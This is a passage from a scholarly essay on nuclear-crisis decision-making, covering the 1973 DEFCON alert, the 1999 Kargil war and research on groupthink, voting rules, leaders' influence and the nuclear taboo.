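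*Leonid Brezhnev's Daily Schedule, 20-29 October 1973* (1973) records two Politburo meetings on 25 October, lasting four and a half hours in total. Brezhnev did not mention the alert in his reply, which Dobrynin (1973) preserved in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. He said he had sent 70 observers to Cairo, and he offered to cooperate with the American ones. Kissinger was plainly relieved, and told Dobrynin he had hoped for such a reply without being "completely sure of it". The UN Security Council then approved its own observers, and the crisis eased.

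Brezhnev seems less steady in Radchenko's account. He was exhausted and mixing sleeping pills with alcohol. Besides the letter, he had asked the Politburo to consider stationing warships off Tel Aviv and letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel. His colleagues quietly dropped both ideas. Radchenko credits Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and possibly others, though he admits the details are unclear. He also thinks the DEFCON 3 alert made Brezhnev more cautious. That gives Kissinger some support, but it doesn't show that a smaller signal would have failed.

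On 29 October Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, warned Brezhnev about his "almost around-the-clock activity" and discussed the growing threat of impeachment in Washington. So at least one Soviet leader understood Watergate better than the Pentagon history suggests. Andropov thought Nixon wanted to use the Middle East to distract Americans from the scandal. He did not treat it as the opportunity to challenge a weak president that Kissinger had feared.

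### Leaders without checks and advisers without a leader

In 1969 the people who could see the alert's dangers did not know its purpose, so they could not argue about it with the few who did. Laird's earlier success in opposing the bombing offensive suggests that an informed objection might have worked. Wheeler's request to be told the objectives mattered because, without them, the Joint Chiefs could not advise the president on whether the alert made sense.

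The advisers in 1973 could raise the alert, but none of them could order the use of nuclear weapons if the Soviets responded in kind. They would have had to wake Nixon, whom they thought too distraught to join a discussion, and ask him to decide within minutes about a confrontation he knew nothing about. They could not use the constitutional procedure for setting aside an incapacitated president, because it requires a vice-president and the office was vacant. If Haig and Kissinger believed that Nixon was unfit, they had a strong reason to avoid any step that might soon require his decision.

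Nixon's advisers and their Soviet counterparts both worked around impaired leaders, but the Soviets dropped their leader's most dangerous proposals, while Nixon's advisers escalated. An adviser who quietly blocks an order, as Kissinger did in Moscow, still takes some of the leader's authority, but the leader can usually repeat the order if he objects. Nixon could not have undone the alert after the Soviets had reacted to it.

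## Four Pakistani generals and the Kargil war, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99, four Pakistani generals sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir. They probably did not give their prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, a full account of the operation until the fighting had started. Nixon's advisers had similarly raised the 1973 alert without waking him.

The Line of Control has divided Kashmir between India and Pakistan since 1972. In May 1998 both countries tested nuclear weapons. On 21 February 1999 Sharif and the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, signed the Lahore Declaration, promising to work towards settling their disputes, including Kashmir. By then Pakistani soldiers were already moving onto mountain posts near the town of Kargil that the Indian army left empty every winter. The posts overlooked the road from Srinagar to Leh, which supplied Indian troops farther north on the Siachen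 glacier. India had seized the glacier in 1984, and the planners hoped that blocking the road would force India to withdraw from it.

### The planning group

General Pervez Musharraf had been army chief only since October 1998. The other planners were Lieutenant General Aziz Khan, his chief of general staff; Lieutenant General Mahmud Ahmed, who commanded the army corps responsible for the area; and Major General Javed Hassan, who led the troops there.

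Lieutenant General Shahid Aziz, who ran the analysis wing of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI, told Dawn in 2013 that the operation was a "four-man show". Most of the corps commanders knew nothing about it at first, and neither did Tauqir Zia, the director general of military operations, who later had to present the plan to others. Shahid Aziz himself learned of it from intercepted Indian radio messages, which showed that the Indians were panicking. He assigned two officers to find out why.

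Musharraf's *In the Line of Fire* (2006) defends this secrecy. If the plan had leaked, he argues, the two armies would have raced for the high ground, as they had at Siachen, and India had the better roads. He concedes that the heads of Pakistan's air force and navy did not know of the plan until India's response "bordered on war hysteria". Surprise was a sound military reason for secrecy, but secrecy meant that the generals did not consult the head of their own air force, who was best placed to tell them what the Indian air force might do.

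The planners relied on four assumptions, according to *The making of the Kargil disaster*, an extract from a book by Zehra based on interviews with many of the people involved. They thought the posts were impregnable, India lacked the will to retake them, no foreign government would put pressure on Pakistan, and the army could pay for the operation from its own funds. They expected India to protest, fight only around Kargil and then tell its public that it had recovered the peaks. They assumed India would keep quiet about its loss, as Pakistan's military ruler had after losing Siachen.

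Khaled Ahmed, in *The Kargil Clique*, reports that Javed Hassan liked to say the "timid Indian" would never fight. Aziz Khan argued that, with both countries now nuclear-armed, a success at Kargil would force the great powers to settle the Kashmir dispute. The plan depended on India being unable to resupply its troops quickly, but the planners had no information about India's stocks in Leh, according to Devasher (2018) in *Did Sharif know about Kargil before Atal's bus yatra?*

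Like Khrushchev in 1962, the generals assumed that they could hide the operation. They planned to broadcast recorded messages in Pashto so that Indian listeners would think Afghan guerrillas had taken the heights. When Tauqir Zia described this plan at a meeting at army headquarters, Shahid Aziz, who was not part of the group, objected that the Indians would soon see through it. After a long discussion Zia agreed that the truth would come out, but the soldiers were already in position.

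### What the generals told Sharif

Musharraf says that the operation was a defensive move within the local commander's powers, so it needed no political approval. He also says that he briefed Sharif anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Devasher, a former Indian intelligence official, compares Musharraf's dates with what others remembered.

| Date in 1999 | Musharraf's account | Other accounts |
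|---|---|---|
| 29 January | The army explained its "defensive maneuver" | Sharif: the briefing was about tourism |
| 5 February | The army explained it again | Sharif: the meeting was outdoors, with tourists nearby. Sartaj Aziz, the foreign minister, was there and also contradicts Musharraf |
| 12 March | The ISI gave a detailed survey of Kashmir and the Line of Control | Sartaj Aziz: the generals spoke of guerrilla activity, not of soldiers crossing the line |
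| 17 May | Tauqir Zia briefed Sharif in detail | Zehra: this was the ministers' first meeting with the planners about the operation |

By Musharraf's own dates, the army approved the plan in mid-January, about two weeks before the first of these briefings, so even in his account nobody asked Sharif for permission.

At the briefing on 17 May, Zia used maps that had symbols but no text, and the Line of Control was hard to see on them. He did not say that Pakistani troops had crossed it. The generals said that guerrillas were doing the fighting and that the army only supplied them. But an ISI general told the same meeting that there were no guerrillas in the area of the operation, so an attentive listener could have asked who was holding the posts. Aziz Khan told Sharif that his name would be "written in golden letters" as the man who won Kashmir.

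Two ministers saw the main weaknesses at once. Sartaj Aziz said that the operation went against the spirit of Lahore and that the United States would not support it. Majeed Malik, a retired general who was minister for Kashmir affairs, asked how supplies would reach the troops in bad weather and what would happen if India used its air force, which it did nine days later. Sharif was relaxed, and asked Sartaj Aziz whether they could ever take Kashmir "through paperwork". None of the serving officers raised a question, although the senior ISI men at the meeting later turned out to have been sceptical. The defence secretary, another retired general, waited until the meeting was over and whispered that the foreign ministry would never be able to handle this.

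Sharif later said his own general had stabbed him in the back. He told Chengappa (2013), in *The Kargil War*, that he learned of the army's role when Vajpayee telephoned to complain. Shujaat Hussain, his former interior minister, called him a liar and said Musharraf had briefed Sharif in March, after which Sharif had the cabinet pray for success. But Hussain was by then prime minister under Musharraf, who had reportedly told him to refute Sharif's story.

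India's official inquiry, the Kargil Review Committee, found no clear evidence but thought that Sharif was probably "fully in the picture". It relied partly on Musharraf's assertions and partly on Indian intelligence's tapes of phone calls between Musharraf, who was visiting China, and Aziz Khan. SDPI's *Kargil Redux* draws the opposite conclusion from the intercepted conversation, and adds that Musharraf undermined his own secrecy by discussing the operation on an open line.

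Sharif probably did not know that Pakistani soldiers were across the line when he welcomed Vajpayee to Lahore in February. Most likely, he knew by March that the army was increasing its support for guerrillas, and liked the idea. The generals' concealment explains his conduct in February much better than his conduct on 17 May, when his foreign minister gave him good reasons to stop and he dismissed them. Ziauddin Butt, then the head of the ISI, remembered Sharif saying that there should be "no withdrawal, no surrender of any post".

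### The retreat and the nuclear reports

Indian patrols ran into the intruders in early May, and by the end of the month the Indian army and air force were attacking the posts. In late June General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, told Sharif and Musharraf that they would bring "war and nuclear annihilation" on their country if they did not pull back. Zinni recalled that Musharraf had encouraged Sharif to see him, that neither man argued, and that Sharif then ordered the withdrawal.

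Musharraf leaves Zinni's visit out of his memoir. He writes that on 2 July he assured ministers that India could not launch an all-out offensive, and that he was dismayed the next night to learn that Sharif was flying to Washington. But Sharif claimed that Musharraf came to the airport to plead with him to get the army out. The American record fits Sharif's version better. Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for the region, says in Outlook's *The General Gets Specific* that President Bill Clinton agreed to the meeting only on the understanding that he would ask for a withdrawal.

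On the morning of the meeting, 4 July, the CIA reported that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use, according to *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world* by Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia. Riedel was the only other person in the room when Clinton asked Sharif whether he had ordered the missile force to prepare. In Dawn's 2002 summary of Riedel's account, Sharif denied it and said that he was against it and feared for his life in Pakistan. Clinton also had a statement ready that would blame Pakistan for the whole crisis. Sharif signed a joint statement promising "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control.

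Musharraf calls any talk of nuclear preparations "preposterous". He says Pakistan had exploded bombs but could not yet deliver one to a target in 1999. Riedel notes in *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009) that Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, gives an account that matches Riedel's own. That is only modest support, because both men relied on the same intelligence. Riedel did not say in 2002 what the Americans had seen. One outside analyst suggested that they might have seen missile trucks leaving their base, which would be compatible with Musharraf's claim, since an army can move missiles it is not ready to fire.

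The movement may also have been a message. A declassified CIA memorandum of 8 June 1999, included in the Clinton Library's *Kashmir* (2026), discusses an earlier confrontation in 1990. Its author thought Pakistan might have concluded from that crisis that the United States would intervene if it saw clear signs of nuclear preparation. The American reports are good evidence that something was happening at the missile bases, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to use the weapons. If Sharif was telling the truth, Clinton knew more about Pakistan's nuclear forces that day than Sharif did.

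### Why India did not cross the line

India's air force began its attacks on 26 May. *The 1962 India-China War and Kargil 1999* (Sukumaran, 2003) records that the cabinet had approved them the day before, on condition that the aircraft stay on the Indian side of the Line of Control. This limit made the fighting much harder, because soldiers had to climb towards the posts while their government forbade them to cut the supply routes behind those posts.

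The formal decision belonged to the Cabinet Committee on Security, a small group of senior ministers. General V.P. Malik, then the Indian army chief, writes in Magzter that the committee first imposed the limit when intelligence still described the intruders as guerrillas. According to StratNews Global, he told the committee on 23 May that the intruders were Pakistani regulars, but the limit stayed in place. He thinks the main reason for it was that both countries now had nuclear weapons, though nobody discussed this with the military leaders. India also wanted to keep the dispute out of the UN Security Council.

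Vajpayee seems to have settled the matter personally. He left most of the talking at these meetings to his national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra. But the air chief, A.Y. Tipnis, recalls in The Weekend Leader's *Vajpayee was firm on not crossing LoC during Kargil* that when he asked again for permission to cross the Line of Control, Vajpayee refused in a voice firmer than Tipnis had ever heard.

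India's restraint was always conditional. Malik asked Vajpayee not to promise it in public, and that evening Mishra told a television channel that the policy "holds good today; we don't know about tomorrow". In June Mishra warned his American counterpart that India could not hold back for long. The CIA expected that mounting casualties and an approaching election would push Vajpayee to attack elsewhere, perhaps by seizing Pakistani territory to trade for the heights, a tactic both countries had used in 1965 and 1971.

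Another Indian prime minister might well have held back. India's deputy ambassador in Washington at the time recalls in Open's *Kargil and Clinton* that American officials were warning India not to cross the Line of Control. The government also wanted to repair its reputation after the nuclear tests. Former Indian officials and officers on a panel described in Brookings' *20 years after Kargil* (2019) agreed that staying on the Indian side had been a military handicap but a political success. But India could tolerate this limit partly because its troops were retaking the peaks. If they had failed, Vajpayee's firmness might have mattered much more, or he might have given way.

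In May 2025 the two governments made their decisions much more openly than in 1999. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April, Prime Minister Narendra Modi let his commanders choose the targets and timing of a response. On 7 May India struck sites across the Line of Control, which Vajpayee had forbidden his forces to cross in 1999, and in Pakistan itself. Pakistan's National Security Committee met the same day under Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, and authorised the armed forces to retaliate. The fighting lasted four days. This time Pakistan's prime minister plainly knew what his army was doing, though the committee's formal approval doesn't show that he could have refused. The army chief, Asim Munir, had publicly acknowledged the army's part in Kargil the year before, which Onmanorama's *Pakistan army chief admits army role Kargil war* (2024)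 calls a rare admission. Deciding openly did not make the governments more cautious, since both struck deeper into each other's territory than they had in 1999.

### Four men or an army?

The idea of taking the heights was older than Musharraf's command. Devasher reports that the military ruler Zia ul-Haq rejected it in the 1980s, and that Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto did the same in the 1990s, when Musharraf, then director general of military operations, presented it to her. Both thought it would lead to a full-scale war. Aziz Khan later urged General Jehangir Karamat, Musharraf's predecessor as army chief, to occupy the posts when the Indians left them for the winter, but Karamat refused.

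Sethi attributes the change to four hawkish commanders who took up their posts in late 1998. Karamat's refusal is the best evidence for this view, because he held the same post in the same army and did not know how the operation would end. Sharif forced him out over a speech proposing a national security council, which was unconnected with Kashmir. Sharif then chose Musharraf, partly because he was the only lieutenant general who had not lobbied for the post. Ali Kuli Khan, the chief of general staff whom Sharif passed over, later criticized the operation, but his criticism is weaker evidence because he knew it had failed and Musharraf was his rival. If Karamat had stayed, the army would probably not have gone to Kargil that winter.

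Amin (2019), a retired major, blames the army as an institution in *Nasim Zehra's Book on Kargil*. He argues that it had adopted Javed Hassan's low opinion of India as doctrine and distributed his writings to all its officers. The army also gave its chief enough independence to begin an operation of this size without asking anyone, and it had resented the loss of Siachen for 15 years. These factors explain why the proposal kept coming back, but not why it was accepted this time or why so many senior officers thought it foolish once they heard of it.

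The four generals met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink. They were close, insulated and alike in outlook, and their leader had wanted such an operation for years. Khaled Ahmed quotes a scene in which Javed Hassan offered his neck if anything went wrong, Mahmud Ahmed insisted that it should be his, and Musharraf claimed the responsibility for himself. But there is little sign that any of them suppressed doubts to preserve the group. They seem to have agreed from the start, and they excluded people who might have disagreed. More open discussion among the four would hardly have helped, but a rule requiring them to tell the prime minister and the air chief about such a plan before any soldier moved might have stopped it.

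The army never held any of them accountable for the failure. Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999, with Aziz Khan and Mahmud Ahmed in key positions. In 2004 Shahid Aziz, by then chief of general staff, ordered a small study of what had gone wrong and how many men had died. Musharraf telephoned him angrily, said it was not the time for such a study, and told him to stop.

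## What studies of many crises and experiments show about groups and leaders

Better procedure might have stopped the Kargil operation. But one case cannot show how often better procedure leads to better results, because luck also affects the outcome. Researchers have tried to address this problem by scoring the decisions in many crises and by putting volunteers through simplified crises in the laboratory.

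### Procedure and outcomes across many crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents and their advisers handled between 1947 and 1973. They scored each decision for Janis's seven procedural defects, and outside experts rated how the crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to do more harm to American interests and were more likely to increase conflict. Janis was testing his own idea, so the outside ratings make the finding more credible.

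With only nineteen cases, though, a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A president who has plenty of time and a weak opponent can consult widely, and he will probably get a good result however he makes the decision.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the scores. He argued that new evidence made the sources behind the score for the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented case in the sample, look incomplete. By then historians had the transcript of 27 October and Rusk's letter about the Cordier plan. Welch also questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good decision process. The original team replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Scholars still disagree about how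 well the ExComm performed, as Qureshi's dispute with Janis illustrates.

Rescoring one case would not overturn a pattern across 19. But if the scorers lacked important evidence about the best-documented crisis, they probably lacked more about the others. They also depended on memoirs and histories by people who knew how each crisis had ended. People are likely to remember the meetings before a success as thorough, and that alone could produce a correlation between good procedure and good outcomes. A single score for a whole crisis can also mislead, if McCauley is right that the ExComm made a hasty decision before its careful one.

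Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested more of Janis's causal chain in 1992. According to Esser, they studied ten decisions, the seven that Janis had analysed and three others he had suggested. Using a method called a Q-sort, coders sorted statements about each group by how well they described it, taking the point of view of the people who had written about the case. The team compared the results with profiles of an ideal groupthink decision and an ideal careful one.

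The comparison supported Janis's classification of his own seven cases. It also classified Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler as groupthink, but not Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. When the team modelled the causal chain, faults in the group's structure and procedure strongly predicted a drive towards agreement. Cohesion, which Janis had considered necessary, predicted it only weakly, and so did a threatening situation.

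Other studies support this. The psychologist Bertram Raven found that the members of Nixon's Watergate group did not much like one another, though they were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to belong. McCauley found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes his own view and members who resemble one another. A study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean found five of Janis's antecedents of groupthink but none of its symptoms, and attributed this to the jury's methodical procedure. If these studies are right, a leader who wants better decisions can worry less about whether the members like one another and more about how the group works.

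The Q-sort study has the same weakness as the 1987 study, because the coders relied on accounts by people who knew the outcome. In 1979 Tetlock avoided part of this problem by analysing public statements that leaders made at the time. Leaders in Janis's groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in his careful cases did. But contrary to the theory, they were no more negative about their opponents.

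Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, provide the most useful check. They studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, so their cases do not overlap with the earlier study's 19, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. They distinguished the influence of the situation (including stress and lack of time), the structure of the group, and the way the group handled information. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to outcomes. The situation mattered very little for either outcomes or how well the group handled information.

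This weakens the excuse that stress and deadlines make bad decisions unavoidable. We can infer little from it about a missile attack, because no president has ever had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. But two teams found a link between procedure and outcomes in separate sets of crises, which is fairly good evidence that the link is real, even if hindsight has exaggerated it.

### Are groups less biased than individuals?

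Researchers can assign people to groups at random in an experiment, which makes it much easier to identify causes. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues report three large experiments on biases that can make people more hawkish, meaning readier to use force. They tested whether people who decide together show less of each bias than people who decide alone.

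One of these biases is a willingness to take bigger risks when losing, like a gambler who doubles his bet to win back his money. Another is the tendency to assume that a harmful act was deliberate, especially if it did a lot of harm. Several of Kennedy's advisers made that assumption when a missile brought down the U-2 over Cuba. People also value a proposal less when it comes from an opponent. This may have affected how Kennedy's advisers saw the missile trade in 1962, although they had other reasons to resist it.

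The groups were just as biased as the individuals. Whether a group had a hierarchy or its members were equals made no significant difference. Groups with more varied members were about as biased as the rest, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?*, that groups seem to make worse decisions in some contexts and may even have a greater appetite for risk when they are losing.

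The experiments show that adding people is not enough to remove a bias. They are weaker evidence about Janis's remedies, which change how a group works and not just its size. The participants also worked online on short tasks, and none knew an adversary as well as Thompson knew Khrushchev.

More time to think might help even when adding people to the group does not. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) argue that people support deterrence from intuition, whereas careful analysis leads them towards diplomacy and cooperation. Most scholars of international relations had associated deterrence with careful calculation. The paper's argument fits the ExComm's shift over several days from favouring an air strike to favouring a blockade. But Bundy moved the other way, from opposing any military action to recommending an air strike after a night's thought.

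### Five-person teams in a game of bluff

Groups also differ in how they turn their members' opinions into a decision. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, tested voting rules in a game like simple poker. A coin toss makes one team strong or weak, and only that team learns the result. That team then chooses whether to escalate or concede. If it escalates, the opposing team must fight or back down without knowing whether it faces a bluff.

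In one version, a team that concedes or backs down loses 4 points and the other team gains 4. If the teams fight, a strong team gains 20 points and its opponent loses 8, while a weak team loses 20 and its opponent gains 8. A strong team should therefore always escalate, and a weak team has to decide whether to bluff.

Standard game theory predicts that weak teams in this version will bluff a third of the time and that opponents will fight a third of the time. At those rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. A weak team's average payoff from bluffing is then ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 4 = −4, the same as its payoff from conceding.

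Kim and colleagues ran four versions of the game, with different payoffs, over 19 sessions. In some sessions, individuals played each other. In others, teams of five voted without discussion, either by majority or under a rule that the team would escalate or fight unless all five voted against it. The researchers call the second rule a unanimity rule, but it let one member commit the team to conflict, the reverse of a veto on attack.

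The voting rule made a large difference. Regression estimates imply that when both choices had the same expected payoff, individuals chose conflict about half the time, majority-rule teams 44 per cent of the time, and teams in which one vote was enough for conflict 82 per cent of the time. Both kinds of team responded to a change in payoffs roughly one and a half times as strongly as individuals. Standard theory, which predicts no difference between voting rules, fitted the results worse than the assumption that everyone had tossed a coin.

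The results fit much better with a model in which members share a common interest but differ randomly in how they see each option. In 21 of 24 comparisons, this model correctly predicted whether conflict would be more or less frequent than in standard theory.

When one vote was enough for conflict, teams facing a possible bluff fought more often in all four versions. But members of weak teams voted less often to escalate, and in two versions their teams bluffed significantly less. In the model, bluffing is worthwhile only if the other side might back down, and an opponent that fights whenever one member wants to rarely backs down. A rule that makes a group quicker to fight can therefore also discourage the other side from provoking it.

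A veto rule could have the opposite effect, since an adversary who knew about it might bluff more. Kim and colleagues did not test that version. Their volunteers earned an average of about $32 and had no leader, so the experiment shows that voting rules can change behaviour but not how much they would change it in a government.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kertzer and colleagues. The teams responded to payoffs better than individuals did, while Kertzer and colleagues' groups were no less biased than individuals. The results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. A majority vote cancels many of the mistakes that members make separately and at random, but it cannot cancel a mistake that most of them share.

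### How much protection does a veto rule give?

Suppose five advisers are considering an attack, and each independently favours it with probability 0.3. The chance that exactly *k* of them favour it is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five, times 0.3 to the power *k*, times 0.7 to the power 5 − *k*.

- Under majority rule, the group attacks if three, four or five favour it. The probability is 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or 0.163 before rounding each term.
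- If one vote for attack suffices, the group holds back only when all five oppose the attack. The probability of attack is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.
- If all must agree, the probability is 0.3⁵ = 0.002, or about 1 in 400.

The same five people, with the same opinions, are therefore more than 300 times as likely to attack under one rule as under another. A veto rule looks extremely safe in this example only because the advisers form their opinions independently. Real advisers read the same intelligence reports, have had similar careers and listen to one another.

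In a simple model of this effect, all five advisers adopt one shared opinion with probability *c*, and that opinion favours attack with probability 0.3. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. Each adviser still favours attack 30 per cent of the time, and *c* is now the correlation between any two advisers' opinions. The chance that all five favour attack becomes 0.3*c* + 0.002(1 − *c*).

| Correlation between advisers | Majority rule | One vote for attack suffices | All must agree |
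|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.163 | 0.832 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.726 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.566 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the risk under a veto rule from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 16. The risk under majority rule changes much less. When the correlation reaches 1, five advisers are no safer than one adviser deciding alone. It is disputed whether three officers on B-59 had to agree before anyone could fire. Even if they did, the rule would have protected the Americans less than it seems, because all three had been through the same heat, bad air and explosions.

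Discussion can increase the correlation. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which some five-person teams took a poll or chatted before voting, and members tended to join the emerging majority. Discussion also spreads information, so banning it would be a mistake, but a leader could ask each adviser for a written opinion before the meeting. Janis's proposal to have a second group work under a different chairman would help for the same reason, provided the two groups did not read the same summary.

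People may also vote differently because they know that others hold a veto. In jury experiments that Kim and colleagues review, voters were more likely to vote strategically under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. A juror with doubts may reason that her vote to convict matters only if everyone else also wants to convict, in which case they are probably right. An adviser who thought this way would give up the independent judgement that makes a veto useful. A preliminary poll reduced strategic voting in the experiments, though such polls also encourage people to join the majority.

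A veto can also block justified retaliation. If an attack on the country were real and each of the five advisers had a 90 per cent chance of correctly favouring retaliation, all five would agree only 59 per cent of the time. Governments that depend on the threat of retaliation would find that hard to accept. The problem is much less serious for a first strike, because refusing to act usually leaves time to reconsider.

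### Do leaders make a difference?

Roosevelt's death in 1945 put a new president in charge of the same war. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They chose such deaths because their timing usually has little to do with how the country is doing. Economic growth often changed noticeably afterward, mainly in autocracies, where fewer institutions limit what a leader can do.

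In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a country's leader with attempts that failed, since a bullet often hits or misses by chance. Comparing countries that had attempts with peaceful ones would have been misleading, because countries where someone tries to kill the leader are probably unstable already. Of the 298 attempts they found between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed the leader. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

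The results for war were weaker and mixed. Killing a leader tended to intensify small conflicts, and some evidence suggested that it shortened wars that were already intense. These results suggest that leaders can affect war, but they don't show that the next leader will usually be more cautious or more aggressive. The clearest findings concern growth and institutions, which leaders influence over years. A nuclear crisis may last only days, and very few leaders of nuclear-armed countries have died during one.

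The nearest example is probably Stalin's death in March 1953, less than five months before the armistice in Korea. His successors may have been readier to end the war, which would be another reason to doubt Eisenhower's belief that his nuclear warning had ended it. But Eisenhower had replaced Truman in January, so both superpowers changed leaders within two months, and timing alone cannot distinguish the effects of the two changes.

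Researchers who study crises directly have to measure leaders' traits and compare what different leaders did. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) did this for every American case in a large international database of crises, controlling for structural conditions such as the difference in power between the two sides. Leaders' traits, how they organised their advisers and the political context still helped explain how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. This is evidence against the idea that the situation dictates what a president does. It is weaker than evidence from leaders' sudden deaths, because a new president arrives with new advisers and often faces different opponents.

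Advisers seem to matter too. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and coded more than 2,500 decisions, ranging from diplomatic cooperation to armed conflict. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was by applying machine learning to their backgrounds and careers. Judging advisers by what they said in the meetings would have made the argument circular.

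Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and as hawks came to dominate a discussion, presidents became more likely to choose conflict. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the president's own hawkishness. They also found that advisers' advice did not simply follow from the office they held, contrary to a common claim in studies of bureaucratic politics. On this evidence, it is too narrow to ask only whether another president would have chosen differently, and not also what the same president would have done with different advisers.

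But presidents choose most of their advisers and decide whom to invite to meetings. Lyndon Johnson stopped including Vice President Hubert Humphrey in discussions of Vietnam in 1965, after Humphrey opposed escalation. A president can also keep a tame dissenter in the room so that a settled decision looks like the result of a debate. If presidents invite hawks after deciding to fight, hawkish meetings will come before conflict without causing it. Jost and colleagues examined several ways this could happen and still found an effect. They also report that the groups' makeup did not just reflect the president's own views. Their case is persuasive for the United States in the Cold War, though it is hard to rule out a president's private intention before a particular meeting as a cause.

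### The case for political culture

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though leaders as different as Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Nixon have had the power to do so. If individual leaders mattered most, we might expect at least one to have used it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using the weapons would be wrong whatever the military advantage.

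Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it is a less convincing explanation for their restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. However, both had reasons for restraint besides a norm against using them, since they worried about their allies, escalation and encouraging other countries to build the bomb. Their commanders also had few targets in those wars that required a nuclear weapon.

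The change in American discussions after 1945 is better evidence for a norm. In 1945 the Interim Committee took the use of the bomb for granted. By 1962 Kennedy wanted to avoid steps that might force him to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had acquired its own in between, so fear of retaliation had grown along with any taboo. But Truman had already balked at killing another 100,000 people in August 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

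Survey experiments suggest that the nuclear taboo is weak among the American public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, but about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed.

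Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, presented survey respondents with a war in which invading Iran would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would force a surrender but kill 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents said they would approve of the strike. Approval was about the same in a version where the strike killed two million.

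These answers had no consequences for the respondents, who might think differently if the decision were theirs. But the answers make it hard to argue that public morality alone has stopped American presidents. If a norm has restrained them, it has probably influenced mainly officials and the presidents themselves. It would then be part of elite political culture, and more fragile than a belief that almost everyone holds.

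Culture can also shape decisions by affecting who gets to make them. Suppose voters and parties reject every candidate who would never use nuclear weapons. A study of that country's leaders would find no effect of pacifism on their decisions, because none of them would be pacifists. The study would measure only the differences that remain after politics has excluded most potential leaders.

This objection applies to almost all the evidence about individuals. When a leader dies, the successor usually comes from the same elite. Jost and colleagues compare hawks and doves who had all reached the White House, so their results show that individual differences mattered among people already acceptable in American politics, but not how much more the decisions would have varied if other kinds of people had been there.

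Individual leaders matter as well as culture, because two people acceptable to the same elite can still disagree about a decision. Karamat and Musharraf both rose to command the Pakistani army, but only Musharraf sent soldiers to Kargil. Culture determines which options seem normal and who gets to choose between them, but in some crises those options include both war and peace.

### Learning only from crises the world survived

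In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, George (1986) called it remarkable that every confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union had ended without a war between their forces. He thought both sides' fear of starting a nuclear war was undoubtedly the main reason. Fear surely did make leaders more careful, but the record cannot show that it was enough, because George would probably not have been writing about these confrontations in 1986 if one of them had led to a nuclear war.

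The record of crises without nuclear war is also less reassuring than it looks, because the crises could have been very dangerous and still not led to war. If each of 20 crises had a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, the world would have about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the world would still have about a 12 per cent chance of avoiding war every time.

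Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everyone, because they will always find that none has happened yet, however likely one was. Critics reply that survival is still more likely in a world where the risk is low, so surviving should make people somewhat more optimistic. The argument also fits nuclear history badly, because a war in 1962 would have killed an enormous number of people but would almost certainly have left survivors who could write about it.

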